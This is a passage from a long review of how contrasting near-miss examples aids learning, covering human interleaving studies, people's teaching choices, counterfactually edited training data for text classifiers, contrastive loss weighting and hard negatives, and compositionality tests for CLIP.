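Kornell and Bjork also devised a task in which they expected interleaving to fail. Students had to find one word that completed six phrases, such as "___ cracker", "___ truck" and "___ arm" (the answer is "fire"), and remember it for a later test. They remembered 34% of the words when the six phrases came together and 22% when phrases from different puzzles were interleaved. The difficulty was finding what the phrases had in common, and putting other puzzles in between made that harder.

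Carvalho and Goldstone (2017), in *The Sequence of Study Changes What Information Is Attended to*, explain both results the same way. People compare each item with the one before it, and they attend to differences if the two come from different categories and to similarities if they come from the same category. The better order draws attention to whichever is harder to find.

Zulkiply and Burt tested this idea on 12 invented picture categories. A "Zas", for example, contained two blue and green shapes and a circle. The defining rules were the same for all 40 students, but half saw simple pictures, with one irrelevant shape, and half saw cluttered ones, with five irrelevant shapes and a more varied layout. With the simple pictures, students scored 51% after blocked study and 33% after interleaved study. With the cluttered pictures, they scored 22% after blocked study and 44% after interleaved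 study. In both groups, most students thought blocking had helped them more.

In their experiments, Carvalho and Goldstone showed students blobs that they described as cells of alien organisms. One curved segment of the outline defined each category. In the high-similarity set, the blobs were alike in most other respects, both within and between categories. In the low-similarity set, the members of a category shared only the defining segment. Interleaving helped students classify new blobs from the high-similarity set, and blocking helped with the low-similarity set. During training, however, students scored better with blocking on both sets, so a teacher who looked only at those scores would have chosen the wrong order for the similar categories.

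The order of study also affects which features people remember. In *The sequence of study changes what is encoded during category learning*, Carvalho and Goldstone tested people on features that were common in a category but didn't distinguish it from the others. People were sensitive to changes in these features after blocked study, but didn't seem to be after interleaved study. This resembles the linear model trained on half-edited data, which gave no weight to any feature that the edits left unchanged. In both cases the learner does well as long as the contrasted examples differ in all the features that matter later.

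The causes may differ despite the resemblance. Carvalho and Goldstone (2022), in *A computational model of context-dependent encodings during category learning*, built their explanation into a model that stores individual examples. How the model stores an item depends partly on how that item relates to the one before it. Ordinary gradient descent has no step that compares one training example with the previous one, so these experiments are not evidence that alternating examples would help a neural network.

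### The evidence as a whole

Brunmair and Richter combined 238 results from 59 papers, with 8,466 participants. They measured the benefit of interleaving as Hedges' g, the difference between the two conditions' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The overall benefit was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the interleaved condition did better than about 66% of those in the blocked condition.

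| Material | Benefit of interleaving (g) |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Words | −0.39 |

Brunmair and Richter found that interleaving had no reliable effect on learning from explanatory texts or tastes, but impaired learning from words. In one of the word studies, people learned French pronunciation rules from example words. In another, they learned concepts defined by features such as "can fly" or "lives underground" from words such as "eagle" and "cave". The examples in the second study had little in common on the surface, so the main task was to find the shared property, as in the "fire" puzzle. Brunmair and Richter warn that few studies used words, and that the tasks in those studies may have caused the impairment.

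The overall figure may also be somewhat too high, because studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. A standard correction for these missing studies lowered it to 0.29. When Brunmair and Richter applied the correction to each type of material separately, they found signs of missing studies only for artificial pictures.

Brunmair and Richter also had five people rate how similar the examples were in each study. Interleaving helped more when different categories resembled each other, as Carvalho and Goldstone's explanation predicts. It also helped more when the members of each category were varied, which is harder to explain because blocking should help people find the features that varied members share. Brunmair and Richter call this result expected, although they predict the opposite in their introduction. The evidence that contrast helps people tell similar categories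 apart is therefore stronger than the evidence about when blocking is better.

### Why similar things are easier to contrast

Dedre Gentner and colleagues propose a reason why contrasts between similar things are useful. They argue that a person who compares two things first matches up their parts and the relations between those parts, a process called structural alignment, and that differences between matched parts then stand out. A hotel and a motel both have rooms, guests and parking, so people can easily point out that motel guests can usually park outside their rooms. A kitten and a magazine differ in many more ways, but people find it harder to name a specific difference because the two have few parts to match.

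In 1994, Gentner and Arthur Markman gave people a list of word pairs and asked them to name one difference for as many pairs as they could in a short time. People named differences for more of the similar pairs than of the dissimilar ones, even though dissimilar things have more differences to choose from.

A near miss leaves fewer explanations for its label than a far miss does, which is a logical reason to prefer it. Structural alignment adds a psychological reason, but alignment only makes a difference easy to notice. McLure and colleagues' sketch-learning program also aligned its examples, and it still made a mistake about wedges based on a correctly matched difference.

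If the benefit comes from comparison, keeping the previous example in view should make contrasts more effective. Carvalho and Goldstone tested this with their blobs. After a student classified a blob, it moved to the left of the screen and stayed there with its correct label while the student classified the next one. Interleaving still helped with the high-similarity categories, by a slightly larger margin than before. Blocking no longer had an advantage with the low-similarity categories, but it did in a follow-up experiment that showed the labels from the start, so the effect of keeping two blobs in view is less certain for those categories.

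### Changes in perception

All these experiments measured whether people gave the right label. People could have improved at this without seeing the pictures any differently. Psychologists have separate evidence about perception itself. After people learn to put two things in different categories, they can get better at telling them apart, an effect called acquired distinctiveness.

In a 1994 study, Robert Goldstone trained people to sort squares by size or by brightness and then asked them to judge whether two squares were identical. People became better at detecting differences in the property they had sorted by, and the improvement was especially clear for squares near the boundary between two categories. Since the second task didn't ask for a category, better memory for labels doesn't obviously explain the improvement.

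People can also get better at telling similar stimuli apart without learning any categories. Sánchez, González and de Brugada (2023) describe experiments in which people or animals see two stimuli, AX and BX, where X is the part they share. Alternating the two makes them easier to tell apart later than showing them in separate blocks does. Some researchers think alternation makes the unique parts, A and B, more noticeable. Others think people form a more unified representation of each unique part, which then attracts less attention.

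Difficult comparisons seem to have a larger effect. People take longer to find a target among similar objects and make more mistakes, but Popov and Reder (2020) argue in *Greater discrimination difficulty during perceptual learning* that this training gives them stronger and more distinct representations than easy training does.

A representation can become more distinct in this sense without changes to the early stages of vision. Mettler and Kellman (2014) report that, for basic visual discriminations, the data tend to favour the explanation that people learn to give more weight to the detectors most useful for the task, while the detectors themselves stay largely the same. Retraining only the final layer of the Waterbirds network worked similarly. Better discrimination after training is therefore weak evidence that contrast reorganises a representation from its earliest stages, even in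 people.

### How people choose examples for a learner

Researchers chose the examples in the experiments above, but Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied which examples people choose when they teach. They asked 40 online workers, most with no programming experience, to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, and analysed the answers of 39. One rule was that the string must be exactly five digits, and another that it must begin and end with square brackets. The teachers could give as many examples as they liked, each marked as fitting the rule or not.

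Many of the negative examples were near misses, which teachers often made by lightly editing a positive example, for instance by following 12345 with 1234. Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within two edits (such as adding or changing a character) of each other. The sets contained 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 when they shuffled the strings at random. The first string in a group was positive in 102 cases and negative in 28, so teachers usually showed a positive example first and then altered it to make a negative one, as Winston did in his arch lesson.

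People do not always teach with minimal pairs. In an earlier experiment that Ouyang and Frank describe, people taught the position of a rectangle by marking positive points inside it and negative points outside it. They put the negative points close to the rectangle's edge, but not close to the positive points. Ouyang and Frank suggest that people may teach complex concepts differently from simple ones.

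Ouyang and Frank showed each set of examples to ten new people, who tried to guess the rule. Many succeeded from a handful of examples, though results varied between rules and between teachers. But the experiment had no comparison group that learned from random strings or unrelated negatives, so it can't show whether the edited examples helped, or by how much.

Some people wrongly concluded that the five digits had to be in increasing order. The pair 12345 and 1234 would allow that mistake, because the digits increase in both strings and only the number of digits differs. A positive example such as 58432 would have ruled it out. Another rule required at least three copies of the letter "a", but some people thought that any repeated letter would do. A negative example such as "bbb" would have corrected them.

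The rectangle experiment also showed that good examples may not be enough. Learners did better with points a teacher had chosen, but only if they knew the points were meant to help. When the researchers told them the same points were random, they did worse. A person who trusts the teacher can consider why the teacher chose this example and not another.

Ouyang and Frank built this kind of reasoning into a computer program. An ordinary learner in their framework judges a rule by how simple it is and how well it fits the examples:

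P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × fit of the rule to the examples.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(rule) is larger for shorter rules. The second learner replaces the fit with the probability that a helpful teacher would choose those examples:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(teacher chooses the examples | rule).

Suppose the teacher says that 12345 fits the rule and 1234A doesn't. Both "exactly five digits" and "any number of digits" are consistent with these examples. A teacher with the second rule in mind would have no reason to use five characters both times, so a learner who expects helpful examples can lean towards the first.

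Ouyang and Frank compared the two learners on the examples from their human teachers. Each learner considered only three candidate rules. The second learner usually gave the correct rule a higher probability than the first did, in one case 0.80 instead of 0.25, and at worst it did about as well. The test was small, and it favoured the second learner by giving it a reasonably accurate model of how people teach.

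Both learners use Bayesian inference over an explicit list of rules, so the result doesn't carry over directly to neural networks trained by gradient descent. Ouyang and Frank note that current learning algorithms typically assume nobody chose the data to be helpful, so they can't take full advantage of teaching. Ouyang and Frank suggest that a neural network might do this kind of reasoning more efficiently, but didn't train one.

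## Experiments on text classifiers trained with minimal edits

In Ouyang and Frank's experiment, people often made a negative example by lightly editing a positive one. In 2019, language-processing researchers paid people to edit ordinary text in much the same way. They used the results to train text classifiers, which are neural networks that choose a label for a passage, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review.

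### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to reverse the verdict of 2,440 IMDb film reviews while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a comment about a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from three stars out of ten to eight. This produced 2,440 minimal pairs, split into 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

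The table shows how often two kinds of classifier labelled the test reviews correctly. The first, a support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The second, BERT, is a neural network already trained on a large body of general text.

| Training reviews | Word weights, on originals | Word weights, on edits | BERT, on originals | BERT, on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
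| 1,707 edits | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the word-weighing classifier trained on originals was useless on the edits. This was partly because it gave "horror" a negative weight and "romantic" a positive one, as those words tended to appear in negative and positive reviews respectively in the sample. The workers had no reason to change these words, so an edited horror review still contained "horror" but was now positive. Training on the edits alone taught the opposite association, just as the linear model gives the spurious feature a negative weight when edited copies outnumber originals. When the classifier was trained on originals and edits together, genre no longer predicted the verdict and these words lost most of their weight.

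Training on the combined set lowered accuracy on the original reviews by 1.4 and 1.7 points compared with training on the same number of unedited reviews. But it usually improved accuracy on text from other sources. Training BERT on the pairs instead of unedited film reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter messages and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

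BERT could also learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, so the workers' edits left some trace. A network that detected this trace could in principle keep the old genre rule for originals and reverse it for edits, without separating genre from sentiment. The gains on other sites are some evidence against this, since nobody had edited those texts.

The second dataset was for inference, in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers edited the premise and the hypothesis separately to produce each of the other two labels, so each of the 1,666 original training examples gained four edited versions.

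These edits targeted a known shortcut. People who write hypotheses for such datasets have habits, such as using "not" for contradictions, and a classifier can exploit them without reading the premise. A classifier trained on 8,300 ordinary hypotheses without their premises labelled 60% of test examples correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label. In the edited data, the same hypothesis often appears with several premises and labels. A classifier trained on only the hypotheses from 8,300 original and edited examples scored 44% on the same test.

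### Contrast sets

Edited pairs are also useful as tests. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers make small changes to test examples from ten existing datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. In one example, a sentence correctly describes two similar chow dogs standing face to face in a photograph. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it answers every example correctly.

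On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edits, with a consistency of 77.8%. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning about numbers in a passage, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, with a consistency of 39.0%. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits weren't simply harder to read. On one of the other three datasets, though, people's scores dropped by almost seven points.

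In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. A parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test got both sentences in such pairs right only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it relied mostly on whether the verb or the noun usually goes with "with", and hardly used the words that followed. In ordinary test sentences, these two cues usually give the same answer, so a parser could score well while relying on only the first.

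Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A model that fails on one has the wrong rule, but a model that succeeds may have the wrong rule too, because nobody can write every relevant edit. They also chose not to supply matching contrast sets for training, in case models learned new shortcuts from them. That concern applies to the film reviews, where the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. Part of BERT's 95.1% on edited reviews may come from having learned how those workers edit.

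### No gain on unfamiliar inference problems

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used a different dataset, MNLI, to test models trained on the inference edits. MNLI takes its premises from ten varied sources, whereas the premises in SNLI, the source of the original examples, describe everyday scenes. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 originals and edits combined, on 8,300 unedited SNLI examples, or on the 1,700 originals alone.

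Classifiers trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on the same number of unedited examples. This may be partly because a minimal edit repeats most of its source. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. If editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assumed, there is no obvious reason to collect edits instead of new examples for training. They still thought edits were valuable for testing.

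One test added the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which does not change the hypothesis's logical relation to the premise. Models trained on the edited set did worse on this test than models trained on either of the other two sets. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened an existing association between negation words and contradiction.

### What each kind of edit taught

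Joshi and He's linear model predicts that training on edits to one robust feature makes a model underuse the others. To test this, they sorted the inference edits by type, trained RoBERTa on 700 originals with 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on edits of each type. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 unedited examples.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
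|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions to 79.3% but lowered it on negations to 55.0%, 14 points below the model trained without edits. Training on insertions also helped with deletions, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type, helped most with the other types but didn't improve accuracy on phrase replacements themselves. Some scores varied by four or five points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

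The pattern was weaker in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested, including from 61% to 71% on changed numbers. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, which may be why the classifier kept using the other features. The linear model also keeps using them to some extent when the share of edits is small.

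With the total held at 1,400 inference examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. With all types included, edited data was better than unedited data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, the unedited examples kept adding new features while the edits repeated old ones, which fits Huang and colleagues' result with 8,300 examples. Stronger models also had less to gain. Using edited instead of unedited data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference within the noise, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

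Joshi and He also found evidence for Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. Among examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradiction was the most common label in the unedited data, and its share was even larger in the edited data. Training on the edited data reduced accuracy on the "false is not true" test from 57.5% to 49.6%. Editors can quickly create a contradiction by adding "not", so their edits reinforced the shortcut they were supposed to remove.

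Word overlap showed a similar skew. When more than 90% of the words in a hypothesis came from the premise, the hypothesis was more likely to follow from the premise in the edited data than in the unedited data. But models trained on either set scored below 10% on a test of this shortcut, so it isn't clear that the extra skew changed their behaviour.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, warns that editors told to rewrite inference examples without using negation as a shortcut may simply find another one.

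### Whether the edited words matter

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to show that the words people edit are the ones a classifier should use. If so, replacing those words with random ones in the training data should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar text. Replacing the other words should reduce it less there, and might even improve it.

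The word-weighing classifier's results were close to this prediction. Trained on intact film reviews, it scored 87.8% on film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. Replacing all the words that people had edited lowered its score by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered the film review score by about 10 points but raised the Yelp score by 1.5. For BERT, noise in the other words lowered the Yelp score by 13.6 points, still much less than the 31.4 points lost to noise in the edited words.

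When Kaushik and colleagues chose the words automatically, using the parts of the text that most influenced a trained classifier, the pattern mostly disappeared. Automatic rewriting was no substitute for human editing either. Every classifier tested did worse on Amazon reviews when trained on sets produced by any of four sentiment-reversing programs than when trained on the same number of unedited reviews.

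These experiments are good evidence that people edit words whose meaning carries over to other kinds of text. They don't rule out Joshi and He's objection that each editor changes only some of those words. Together, the experiments and the objection suggested that researchers should look for more varied edits.

### Edits written by language models

In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write the edits. To make the edits more varied, their system searched millions of sentences for ones that resembled the original but had the opposite label, then gave GPT-3 words from the results. Without these words, GPT-3 changed the hypothesis "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135", but with them it wrote that the taxes were probably over $135.

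Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 edits to the full MNLI training set and tested the resulting models on HANS, a set of inference problems designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's unaided edits and 72.6% with the varied edits. The unaided edits involved negation about twice as often as the varied ones. Film-review classifiers trained with the varied edits scored higher on Twitter messages than those trained with the 2019 human edits (78.1% against 75.8%), but lower on contrast sets (84.6% against 86.7%).

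Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of the varied edits by hand and found that about 40% had the wrong label. The linear model suggests why the edits could still help. If half the data consisted of edits and 40% of those left the robust feature unchanged, the weights would be 0.31 on the robust feature and −0.06 on the spurious one, so the model would still rely mainly on the robust feature.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, questioned whether edits should be minimal. They used one language model trained only on positive reviews and another trained only on negative ones. To reverse a sentence's sentiment, they had the model with the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that had to mention the same things, such as "movie" or "plot devices". The new sentences were more fluent than earlier automatic edits but much further from the originals.

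The next table compares RoBERTa classifiers trained on about 8,200 original sentences, with either no edits or 2,203 edits added.

| Edits added | Film contrast sets | Twitter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| Loose machine edits | 90.0% | 78.7% | 91.9% |
| Minimal human edits | 92.8% | 80.3% | 91.9% |

The loose edits helped, though less than the human ones on two of the three tests. When Howard and colleagues stopped requiring the edits to mention the same things as the originals, the results were little more than new reviews with the opposite verdict, and accuracy fell on every test except ordinary film reviews. They concluded that the best degree of similarity is somewhere between a minimal edit and an unrelated example. A looser edit is more likely to change every sign of sentiment in a sentence, but also more likely to change its genre. These edits were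 also unreliable, since only about half of a sample of 50 had reversed the sentiment.

*DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3 to generate edits of inference examples on a larger scale and measured sensitivity, a model's ability to tell an example from its edited version. Adding these edits to an existing inference dataset raised sensitivity by more than 20% on human-written edits, but only marginally on an edited test set drawn from that dataset.

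### The method in 2025 and 2026

Better language models have made edits easier to produce, so much recent work is about checking them. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edits in response to feedback, so that more of them succeed in changing the label. It also reports that, among earlier methods, the one that worked best on inference problems changed noticeably more of the text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) checks its rewrites with a second language model and five automatic tests. For instance, a rewrite must contain no profession words and be 0.75 to 1.30 times as long as the original.

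The benefits for training remain uneven. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), machine-written edits in several languages generally made topic classifiers more robust. The edits also improved natural language inference in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili but hurt it in English, where the earlier results were disappointing too. *Macro* (2026) found that most of the improvement on two topic-classification datasets came from ordinary fine-tuning. Its own edits added a little more, while edits from another method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%.

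Researchers have also used the method for tasks beyond simple labels. *CoCoGEC* (2026) applies it to grammar correction and notes that earlier studies had concentrated on classification. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Editing an answer to improve one quality, such as its accuracy, can also change features that shouldn't affect the score. These side effects are hard to remove from the edit, so the paper adds training examples in which a pair of answers is matched with an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so the reward model learns not to prefer one for features that changed by accident.

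Contrast sets have developed similarly. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tests AI reviewers with two kinds of edits to scientific papers. One damages the reasoning, while the other changes only the surface, such as switching from American to British spelling. A reviewer that reacts equally to both is detecting edits in general rather than flawed reasoning. People who checked the reasoning edits judged that 90.2% made the paper unsound, but only 79.4% were minimal.

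### Accuracy as evidence of separation

A classifier that labels both members of a minimal pair correctly has responded to the feature that changed. The features that stayed the same may still influence it, though not enough to override that change. To find out whether genre affects the classifier's judgement of sentiment, a researcher also needs pairs in which the genre changes and the sentiment stays the same. Most of the experiments above used only edits meant to change the label.

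Accuracy also can't show where in a network a separation happens. The loss of weight on "horror" and "romantic" is the closest these experiments come to a measurement inside a model, but that classifier received each word as a separate input, so it had no learned representation in which genre and sentiment could be mixed. BERT does have one, and the edited reviews might have changed that representation or, as in the Waterbirds experiment, only how the final layer used it. Editing inputs at test time can even improve a model's answers without changing anything the model has learned.

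A direct test would measure the angle between BERT's directions for genre and sentiment after training on edited pairs, and compare it with the angle after training on the same number of unedited reviews. *PairCFR* (2024) addresses this question more closely by training on the edited pairs with contrastive learning, which acts directly on the representations.

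## Training objectives that push similar examples apart

Contrastive learning compares the representations of several examples at once. It moves the representations of matching examples closer together and those of non-matching examples further apart, so a near miss can affect training far out of proportion to its share of the data.

### How the loss weights each example

Each comparison starts from one example, called the anchor. The positive is an example that belongs with it, such as a differently cropped copy of the same photograph. The negatives are examples that don't, usually other photographs from the same batch of training data. The loss compares their representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With s⁺ for the similarity between anchor and positive, and sₖ for the similarity between anchor and negative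 k, the standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ))].

The developer chooses the temperature τ. Training increases the fraction, which approaches 1 as the positive becomes much more similar to the anchor than any negative is.

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the push on each similarity. Let Pₖ, the softmax weight of negative k, be its term exp(sₖ/τ) divided by the whole denominator. Then

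∂L/∂sₖ = Pₖ/τ and ∂L/∂s⁺ = −(1/τ) Σₖ Pₖ.

The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its weight and pulls the positive closer with a strength equal to the sum of these pushes. The ratio of two negatives' weights is exp((s₁ − s₂)/τ), where s₁ and s₂ are their similarities to the anchor and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a near miss with similarity 0.9 gets exp(7), or about 1,100, times the weight of a far negative with similarity 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it gets only about twice the weight.

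Far negatives can still get much of the push if there are enough of them. In a batch with one such near miss, a thousand far negatives with similarity 0.2 would together get 48% of it. *Concrete Jungle* (Im, Madhwal and Gupta, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in models of images and text, where easy pairs overwhelm the subtle ones. And if the batch contains no near miss, the weighting has none to emphasize.

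Wang and Liu also tried a simpler loss that pushes all negatives away equally hard. It did much worse, but became competitive when they used only the most similar negatives. A network trained at the opposite extreme, where only the nearest negative affects the loss, learned nothing useful. The contrastive loss approaches this extreme as its temperature approaches zero.

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) uses labels to choose the positives. Every example in the batch with the anchor's label is a positive, and the loss averages over this set, P:

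L = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [exp(sₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ)],

where p runs over the positives and a over every example in the batch except the anchor. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best accuracy in its image experiments.

Labels alone don't separate correlated concepts. If every answer labelled "malicious" contains insecure code and no other answer does, the network can group answers by malice or by insecurity. A near-miss example is insecure code that a teacher asked for, labelled "harmless". If the network has been grouping by insecurity, this negative is close to a malicious anchor and gets a very large weight until the network represents some other difference between them.

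### Hard negatives and false negatives

A hard negative is a non-matching example that the model currently represents as very similar to the matching one. A near miss often starts out as a hard negative but stops being one when the model learns to tell it apart from the matching example.

Random batches contain few hard negatives, so Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, favour them deliberately. For an anchor x with representation f(x), they choose a negative x⁻ with probability

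q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β f(x)·f(x⁻)) p(x⁻),

where p(x⁻) is its ordinary frequency in the data. Setting β to zero gives ordinary sampling, and raising it favours examples closer to the anchor.

Unlabelled data contain false negatives, which are examples that the loss pushes away from the anchor even though they belong with it. If the anchor is a photograph of an oak, the negatives may include another oak, which will probably be among the most similar to the anchor. Suppose a tenth of the negatives are false and have similarity 0.7 to the anchor, while the rest have similarity 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, even the ordinary loss applies 94% of its push to the false negatives, and favouring hard negatives increases that share.

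Robinson and colleagues treat the sampled negatives as a mixture of true and false ones. They estimate the false part from altered copies of the anchor and subtract it. The estimate is approximate, and its errors do more damage as β rises, so the developer has to compromise on the value of β. Wang and Liu found a similar trade-off with temperature. On a set of small photographs, a temperature of 0.07 spread the representations out more evenly, but 0.2 kept related images closer together.

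Edited examples with known labels avoid this guesswork, but wrong labels do more harm in a contrastive loss than in a linear model, where a mislabelled edit counts the same as any other example. An edit that failed to change the label would be a false negative very close to its anchor, so the contrastive loss would give it one of the largest weights in the batch. Wrong labels were common among Dixit and colleagues' machine-written edits.

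Robinson and colleagues also prove that if every negative is a true one and as hard as possible, the best possible representation puts all members of a class at a single point and places the classes as far as possible from their nearest neighbours. This separates the labelled classes cleanly but erases every difference within a class. The theorem doesn't establish which features a real network will use to place a new example.

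### Captions with swapped words

OpenAI trained CLIP on photographs and their captions with a contrastive loss. Each photograph's own caption is its positive, and the other captions in the batch are its negatives. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP was largely insensitive to word order. It often failed to distinguish "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse".

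The researchers think models make little use of word order because the other captions in a batch usually describe quite different scenes, so the words alone identify the right one. Even on standard tests of matching photographs to captions, shuffling the words reduced most models' accuracy only slightly. To create NegCLIP, they therefore fine-tuned CLIP with extra negatives, made by swapping words or phrases within each caption, and added similar photographs to each batch.

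| Task | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which thing acts on, or lies beside, which | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Which object has which property | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Original word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Original word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

However, a model can reject a caption about grass eating a horse without seeing the image, because the caption is implausible. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that text-only models, which judged only a caption's plausibility or grammar, beat the best CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that GPT-2, an old language model, scores 97% to 98% on the word-order tasks without seeing any images.

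Hsieh and colleagues built a new test, also called SugarCrepe. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions and removed any that still fitted the photograph. They then discarded examples until plausibility and grammar no longer predicted which caption was correct. The table compares how versions of CLIP fine-tuned on the same photographs did on this test and on one built by the older methods.

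| Negatives used in fine-tuning | Swaps, older test | Swaps, SugarCrepe | Replacements, older test | Replacements, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Swapped words | 94.5% | 76.2% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Replaced words | 90.0% | 74.9% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| (People) | 100% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% |

Training on swaps added 26 points on the older swap test but only 5 on SugarCrepe. The swapped captions differed from the originals in plausibility as well as meaning, and much of the apparent progress came from learning to spot odd captions.

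### Edits that keep the meaning

Fluent negatives leave another shortcut open. If every edited caption in training is wrong, a network can reduce the loss by learning to detect edits. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with hard positives, which are small edits that keep a caption correct. These are the similarity scores for a photograph of brown grass:

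| Caption | CLIP | After training on hard negatives | After training on both kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "chestnut grass" | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |
| "blue grass" | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |

Training on hard negatives put "brown" above "blue", as intended, but it also put "chestnut" below "blue".

The next table gives results for captions with a replaced word or phrase. In the last column, a model succeeds only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one, which would happen a third of the time by chance. People succeeded 97% of the time.

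| Edits used in training | Original beats wrong caption | Both correct captions beat wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 61.6% | 46.8% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% |
| Hard positives only | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Both | 69.0% | 58.0% |

Models trained on hard positives alone learned roughly the opposite, that edits never matter. Training on both gave the best result, but it beat hard negatives alone by only 2.3 points. The benefit was also limited to the type of edit used in training, since a model trained on both kinds of swap scored only 51.6% on replacements. Looser paraphrases did not give the same benefit. Adding them to an earlier model's training raised its score on replacements only from 44.5% to 45.0% and lowered its score on swaps from 61.6% to 45.4%.

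*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Adding a hard negative improved scores on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++, a successor that also tests whether a model recognises when differently worded captions have the same meaning. Adding several correct captions per image, with a loss term that kept their representations close together, significantly improved the SugarCrepe++ score and slightly lowered the SugarCrepe score.

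These tests all edit only the captions, whereas *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) edits both the captions and the pictures. It has 1,776 pairs of synthetic pictures. The two pictures in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether a tin is red or blue, and on average only 8% of the pixels change. A model passes if it scores both correct pairings of picture and caption higher than both wrong ones, which has a one-in-six chance of happening at random.

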